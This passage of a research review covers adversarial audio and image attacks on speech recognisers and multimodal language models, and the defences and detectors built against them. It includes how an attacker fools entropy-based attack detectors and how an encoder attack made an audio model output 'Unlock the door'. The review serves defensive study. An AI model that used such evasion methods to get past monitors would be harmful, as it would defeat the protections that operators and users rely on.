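| Public model | 24.2% | 21.7% | 24.8% | 32.7% |
| Also the training method | 44.1% | 44.7% | 40.7% | 48.9% |
| Also the private training data | 48.6% | 49.1% | 45.2% | 53.4% |
| The private model itself | 57.5% | 58.3% | 54.5% | 61.0% |

Most of the increase comes from knowing the method, and both the method and the code are public. Training a defended Whisper medium on 30 hours of audio took about 21 hours on one consumer graphics card, so a determined attacker could easily do the same. An organisation that adopts TransferBreaker should therefore plan for an error rate above 40% against such an attacker.

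Standard adversarial fine-tuning does nearly as well as TransferBreaker against these stronger attackers. Its average error rate against an adaptive attacker is 45.0%, 1.9 points worse than TransferBreaker's. When the attacker has the private model, the two methods differ by at most 0.6 points in all four cases. Nafez and colleagues report no error bars, because repeating the training would be too expensive, so differences this small may be chance. TransferBreaker is clearly better against attackers who have the public model and haven't built their own defended copy.

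### Robust image encoders

For language models that accept images, the usual defence is to retrain only the image encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues' *Robust CLIP* used an objective much like TransferBreaker's second part:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one. The loss involves no text, so this avoids the cost of long outputs altogether. Because the new encoder gives nearly the same vectors for clean images, a developer can also put it into LLaVA without retraining the language model. The method, called FARE, protected LLaVA much better against targeted attacks than against untargeted ones.

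Later methods mostly change how the encoder learns. *AdPO* (2025) fine-tunes it with preference optimisation, which rewards the model for favouring one output over another. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) moves the adversarial training to the stage where LLaVA learns to follow instructions about images. It uses only three PGD steps per example to limit computation, and compares encoders already trained on attacked images.

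The gains over FARE have been modest. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) tests its method, DAFT, at a limit of 8/255, where LLaVA with its original encoder fails almost completely. DAFT beats FARE by an average of 1.8 points on the caption score CIDEr and by 1.4% in accuracy on questions about images. It beats TeCoA, an older method that trains the encoder to match attacked images to their labels, by 8.0 points and 0.6%. TeCoA still does best on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photos.

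## What do the attacks show about the model's output distribution?

An error rate measures how often an attack works, but not how the attack changes the model's output probabilities. Calling the output distribution fragile could mean three different things, and each needs its own measurement.

| Claim | Measurement |
|---|---|
| A small change to the input costs the reference token its first place | The margin between the reference token and its strongest rival, before and after the attack |
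| The probability moves to one confident wrong token instead of spreading over many | The entropy at each position |
| One wrong token spoils the tokens after it | The error rate when the earlier text is the reference, compared with the rate when it is the model's own output |

One claim can be true without the others. For example, a decoder could assign high probability to a wrong word and then get the rest of the sentence right. It could also spread probability across many tokens at every position without any error causing the next.

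### Losing first place

The evidence for the first claim is strong, because greedy decoding produces a wrong token only when the model gives that token a higher probability than the reference token. *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) attacked seven versions of three recogniser designs in English, German, Italian and Mandarin. On average, the perturbation's peak was 24 to 27 dB below that of the speech. PGD changed the transcripts of all 100 recordings on all seven versions.

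But this doesn't show that the reference tokens were only just ahead on clean speech. If the margin $m$ is roughly linear in the input, the smallest $L_\infty$ limit that lets a rival catch up is

$$\epsilon \approx \frac{m}{\sum_i \left|\partial m / \partial x_i\right|}.$$

Suppose the reference token has a probability of 0.96 and the next most likely token has 0.03. The margin is then $\log 32$, or about 3.5. If a recording has 160,000 audio samples and each has a slope of 0.0125, the slopes sum to 2,000, and a limit of about 0.0017 is enough to eliminate the margin. Gao and colleagues used a larger limit, 0.002, on Whisper. If the slopes were one tenth as steep, the limit would have to be about 0.017.

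A successful attack puts an upper bound on the ratio of margin to slope. To find out whether a small margin or a steep slope let the attack succeed, a researcher would also have to measure the margins on clean speech, because they can't be calculated from error rates.

### Confident errors and uncertain ones

The entropy at a position is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and about 10.8 when 50,000 tokens share it equally.

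Suppose an attack lowers the reference token's probability to 0.05. If one other token has probability 0.90 and another has 0.05, the entropy is 0.39. If ten other tokens have probability 0.095 each, the entropy is 2.39. The cross-entropy loss is 3.0 in both cases, so raising the loss may produce either distribution.

Hussain and colleagues, who attacked a video model through the soundtrack, measured confidence instead of entropy. They defined confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens the model generated. The table gives the average score on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, before and after each attack.

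| Objective | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the answer | 0.816 | 0.756 |
| Audio encoder | 0.930 | 0.800 |
| Less attention on video | 0.935 | 0.838 |
| More attention on audio | 0.935 | 0.712 |
| Random attention | 0.798 | 0.713 |
| Hidden states | 0.930 | 0.822 |
| All six | 0.930 | 0.850 |

On questions that the combined attack flipped from right to wrong, the model's average confidence was 0.93 in its right answers and 0.85 in its wrong ones. This supports the second claim for this model. If the answer is a single token, a probability of 0.85 leaves 0.15 for all other tokens.

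The score can hide uncertainty in longer answers. Suppose an answer has three tokens: the letter of the chosen option, a full stop and the end-of-sequence token. If their probabilities are 0.6, 0.99 and 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.84, well above the 0.6 for the letter, which is the only token that matters.

Hussain and colleagues conclude that such failures would be hard to detect by monitoring the model's uncertainty. Two averages can't establish that, because detection depends on how much the clean and attacked scores overlap. If the clean scores all fell between 0.91 and 0.95 and the attacked ones between 0.83 and 0.87, a threshold of 0.89 would separate them perfectly. If both sets ranged from 0.4 to 1, no threshold would work well.

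The clean column gives mixed evidence on whether weaker attacks flip the least certain answers first. In this comparison, the likelihood attack flipped few answers, and their average clean confidence was 0.816. The combined attack flipped nearly all the answers, and their average was 0.930. But the hidden-state attack also flipped few answers, and their average was 0.930 too.

The evidence is weaker on the other two datasets. Confidence on AVSD's free-form descriptions was about 0.65 with or without an attack, but the success rates there are hard to interpret. The column headings for Music-AVQA contradict the stated differences, so confidence either fell by 0.03 to 0.11, if the differences are right, or rose by that much, if the headings are.

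Qwen2-Audio, a different audio model, became much less certain. Its perplexity averaged 10.26 under the louder optimised noise. Perplexity is one divided by this confidence score, so that average is equivalent to a confidence of about 0.10, compared with 0.74 for random noise. A few extreme transcripts can raise the average a lot, but the model was also unusually uncertain on most of the attacked transcripts.

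So attacked models don't always make confident errors. The two studies used different models, tasks and attacks, and any of these could explain why their results differ. For example, transcribing a sentence requires many choices from a large vocabulary, while a multiple-choice question has only a few options.

### Detecting attacks from the probabilities

If attacks made models uncertain, a defender could detect them without knowing the correct transcript. Pizarro and colleagues built a detector on this idea. At each step, it computes the output distribution's entropy, its highest, lowest and median token probabilities, and two measures of how much it changes by the next step. The detector then takes the mean, median, maximum and minimum of each of these six quantities over the recording, which gives 24 scores.

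Pizarro and colleagues' simplest detector fits a normal distribution to one score on clean recordings and flags any recording whose score is unlikely under it. Another detector, a small neural network, uses all the characteristics and was trained on 80 clean recordings and 80 targeted attacks. They measured both by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked recording as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

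Both detectors scored 0.99 on targeted attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's method. When the unattacked recordings contained background noise and echo, the simple detector still scored 0.97 and the network 0.95.

The results on untargeted attacks were worse. The next table gives the range of word error rates across the seven recognisers and the average detection scores. Besides PGD, Pizarro and colleagues used two attacks that don't need gradients. The genetic attack tries random changes and keeps the most useful ones, while the Kenansville attack removes some frequencies from the speech.

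| Untargeted attack | Word error rate | Simple detector | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 90–126% | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Genetic | 18–44% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Kenansville | 41–74% | 0.90 | 0.92 |

A detector with a score of 0.87 still needs a fixed threshold before it can be used. Pizarro and colleagues aimed for false alarms on at most 1% of clean recordings while catching at least half of the attacks. For targeted attacks, the simple detector was right 91.6% of the time, with 1% false alarms. For untargeted attacks, it was right only 69.5% of the time and flagged 49% of the clean recordings, too many for any transcription service to use it. Combining several simple detectors lowered the false alarms only to between 41% and 43%. The neural network had 15% false alarms and about the same accuracy as the simple detector.

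The targeted method may be easier to detect because it may leave the target tokens only slightly more probable than the alternatives. It keeps making the noise quieter as long as the model still outputs the target. PGD keeps raising the loss even after a wrong token has become the most probable, which can make that token more probable still. The comparison also favours detection of targeted attacks, because Pizarro and colleagues used those attacks to train the neural network and to choose which simple detectors to combine.

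Detecting an attack doesn't by itself show that the probability spread out. The simple detector flags unusually high or low scores, so an attack that made the model unnaturally certain could also trigger it. Averaging over the recording can also hide a real change. If the entropy is 0.2 at nineteen positions and an attack raises it to 2.4 at the twentieth, the mean rises only to 0.31. This may partly explain why the genetic attack, which changes few words, is so hard to detect.

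The results also vary a lot between recognisers. Under PGD, the simple detector scored 0.998 on an English recogniser that used an LSTM (an older type of network) and a separate language model. On an English Transformer, the simple detector scored 0.75 and the neural network detector scored 0.52, close to guessing, even though the Transformer's word error rate under attack was 102%. The Transformer is the most similar of the seven recognisers to Whisper, which Pizarro and colleagues didn't include.

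An attacker who knows about the detector can also make wrong output look ordinary. Pizarro and colleagues added a penalty to their targeted attack that kept the detector's scores close to their average on clean speech. The attack still produced the chosen sentences, and the detectors' average accuracy fell to between 45% and 61% (guessing gives 50%). The noise had to be much louder, peaking 5 to 18 dB below the speech instead of 31 to 54 dB.

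Because the noise was loud, Pizarro and colleagues could again identify most of the attacks with a second check, which compared the transcripts of each recording before and after filtering. But the attacker in this test hadn't prepared for the filter, and earlier results with vocoders and denoisers suggest that preparing would help the attacker.

### What happens after the first wrong word

Gao and colleagues write that each token an autoregressive model predicts influences all its later predictions. This is true by design, because the decoder receives its own earlier output, but the influence could be large or negligible. Their published examples of attacked Whisper transcripts give a rough indication of its size.

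One recording contains the words "sweynheim and pannartz began printing", which name two early printers. Under PGD, the last part becomes "clan herbs begin in renting". SAGO produces "claim herbs begin renting", and MI-FGSM produces "clan herbs begin grinsling". The first two outputs consist of real words, while "grinsling" is an invented word that follows English spelling patterns.

All three transcripts contained errors before this point. The PGD version opens with "With a 14-a-tip to the dog". Yet "clan herbs begin" still resembles "pannartz began" and comes in the right place, so the decoder was evidently still using the audio after a long run of errors.

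Another recording begins "they printed very few books in this type". PGD changes the output to "There's quite a very few dobs on the street". The opening is wrong, but the "very few" that follows is correct. The next sentence, "It's very close to New York, so I'm more alanists", starts fluently but ends in an invented word, and it has little to do with the speech, which is about the first books printed in Rome.

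These transcripts are only a handful of examples, and they don't include probabilities. The model may have assigned low probability to some words in a fluent sentence. It may also have assigned high probability to parts of an invented word, because the later pieces of "grinsling" may be easy to predict once the decoder has written the first.

The genetic attack changed 77% of the transcripts from Pizarro and colleagues' English Transformer but produced a word error rate of only 17.8%, so the changed transcripts had roughly one wrong word in four. If one wrong word usually ruined the rest of the sentence, the error rate should have been much higher, unless most of the errors came near the end.

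PGD makes nearly every word wrong, but this doesn't show that the errors spread. Its objective directly lowers the probability of every reference token, so all the words could be wrong even if no error affected the next. The clearest signs of spreading are the repetition loops, where the decoder's own text seems to help keep the loop going, and the Portuguese train sentence that became a subtitling credit.

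### Is the encoder to blame?

All three claims are about probabilities that the decoder computes from the encoder's vectors, without access to the sound itself. If an attack makes those vectors resemble the ones for someone saying "clan herbs", a decoder that writes "clan herbs" is decoding them correctly. The output would then be wrong because the attack damaged the encoder's representation.

This explanation is plausible because attacks on the encoder alone can even control what a model writes. Ziv and colleagues, for example, made Qwen2-Audio write "Unlock the door" this way. The similar mishearings in the printing example are also consistent with this explanation, since different attacks on the same encoder may blur the same sounds in the same way.

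Nafez and colleagues offer more direct evidence from their work on protecting private copies of public models. On Polish speech, they measured how far each attack moved a model's internal vectors from their values for the clean recording. Recordings with larger displacements tended to have higher character error rates.

This correlation fits the encoder explanation, but it also fits the alternative. Any change to the sound can reach the decoder only through the vectors, so every successful attack has to move them. To a first approximation, the margin changes by

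$$\Delta m \approx \lVert \nabla_E m \rVert \, \lVert \Delta E \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\Delta E$ is the displacement of the vectors, $\nabla_E m$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to them, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two. The distance $\lVert \Delta E \rVert$ is only one of three factors. If the decoder is extremely sensitive in one direction, so that $\nabla_E m$ is large, a small displacement in that direction does a lot of harm, and it would be reasonable to blame the decoder. A third cause could also produce the correlation. Fast or unclear speech may be easier to displace and harder to transcribe.

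Nafez and colleagues penalised the displacement during training and report that this made the model more robust. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, because the same training also teaches the decoder to write the correct text for attacked recordings.

A cleaner experiment would change one internal quantity without changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues did this for repetition loops, mostly in image models. When they weakened selected signals in one early layer while the model was running, the share of looping answers fell by an average of 57%. A similar experiment on an attacked recogniser could move the encoder's vectors partway back to their clean values and record when the correct words return.

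### Separating the sound from the earlier text

A two-by-two test could separate the damage done by the altered sound from the damage done by earlier wrong words. The researcher gives the decoder either the clean or the attacked recording, with either the reference text so far or the text the model wrote under attack. For each combination, the researcher records the margin, the entropy and whether the next word is correct.

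The table shows error rates that three different explanations might produce. The numbers are invented.

| Explanation | Clean sound, reference text | Attacked sound, reference text | Clean sound, attacked text | Attacked sound, attacked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sound does nearly all the damage | 3% | 55% | 5% | 58% |
| Wrong words cause more wrong words | 3% | 15% | 45% | 58% |
| The damage needs both | 3% | 15% | 8% | 58% |

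An ordinary attack produces only the last column, where all three explanations give the same result. In the bottom row, the attacked sound alone adds 12 points to the error rate and the wrong text alone adds 5. If these effects added up, the combined error rate would be 20%. The other 38 points come from the combination. This could happen if the decoder can ignore a wrong word when the sound is clear but relies on it when the sound is damaged. Nafez and colleagues explain the Portuguese example in a similar way.

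The main practical difficulty is deciding which word should come next after a wrong opening. After "There's quite a very", it should be "few", because "very" lines up with the reference. But if the opening is a subtitling credit and the reference is a sentence about a train, nothing lines up. The researcher can avoid this problem by keeping the reference text, replacing only its last word with the wrong one, and tracking the next ten words. A random wrong word could serve as a control, since teacher forcing gives the decoder little practice with errors of any kind.

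The test would take very little computing time, because every PGD step already runs the decoder on attacked audio with the reference text, and the researcher would only have to save the probabilities. Olivier and Raj released their attacked recordings, so Whisper could be tested without any new attacks. None of the results above comes from such a test, though someone may have run one elsewhere.

If attacked audio causes errors even when the decoder is given the reference text, the fault could lie in the encoder or in how the decoder uses the encoder's vectors. Training a second, simple decoder on vectors from clean audio and testing it on vectors from attacked audio could help separate the two. If the second decoder still produces the right words, the vectors retain the information and the original decoder is misusing it. If it also fails, a fault in the encoder becomes more likely, although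 both decoders could share a weakness.

### Worst cases and ordinary use

An attack searches a huge set of possible perturbations for a harmful one. Its success shows that one exists and that gradients can find it, but not how often anything like it occurs, so none of these attacks measures how reliable a model is on ordinary recordings. Olivier and Raj distinguish robustness to average disturbances from robustness to the worst one, and their white-noise control shows how much the two can differ.

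In the example with a margin of 3.5, an attack that changes each sample by 0.002 can shift the margin by up to 4, while random changes of the same size typically shift it by only about 0.01. A model that is very reliable in faint random noise can therefore still fail under an equally faint attack.

Real background noise is less orderly than this, but it still causes far fewer errors than an attack. Pizarro and colleagues' English Transformer had a word error rate of 3.1% on clean speech and 11.9% on recordings with added background noise and echo. PGD raised it to 102%, even though the background noise was about 12 dB louder than the PGD perturbation relative to the speech.

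Calibration is another separate property. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the tokens it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct. To check this, a researcher collects many predictions on ordinary inputs, both right and wrong, groups them by probability, and measures the fraction that are correct in each group.

The confidence figures for AVQA can't be used to check calibration because they include only answers that the attack flipped from right to wrong. Average confidence was 0.93 for the right answers before the attack and 0.85 for the wrong answers after it. The figures do show that confidence is a poor guide to correctness under the combined attack, which left only 3.9% of all answers correct. But a model could be perfectly calibrated on ordinary videos and still behave this way, because an attacker chose the sound to make it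 fail.
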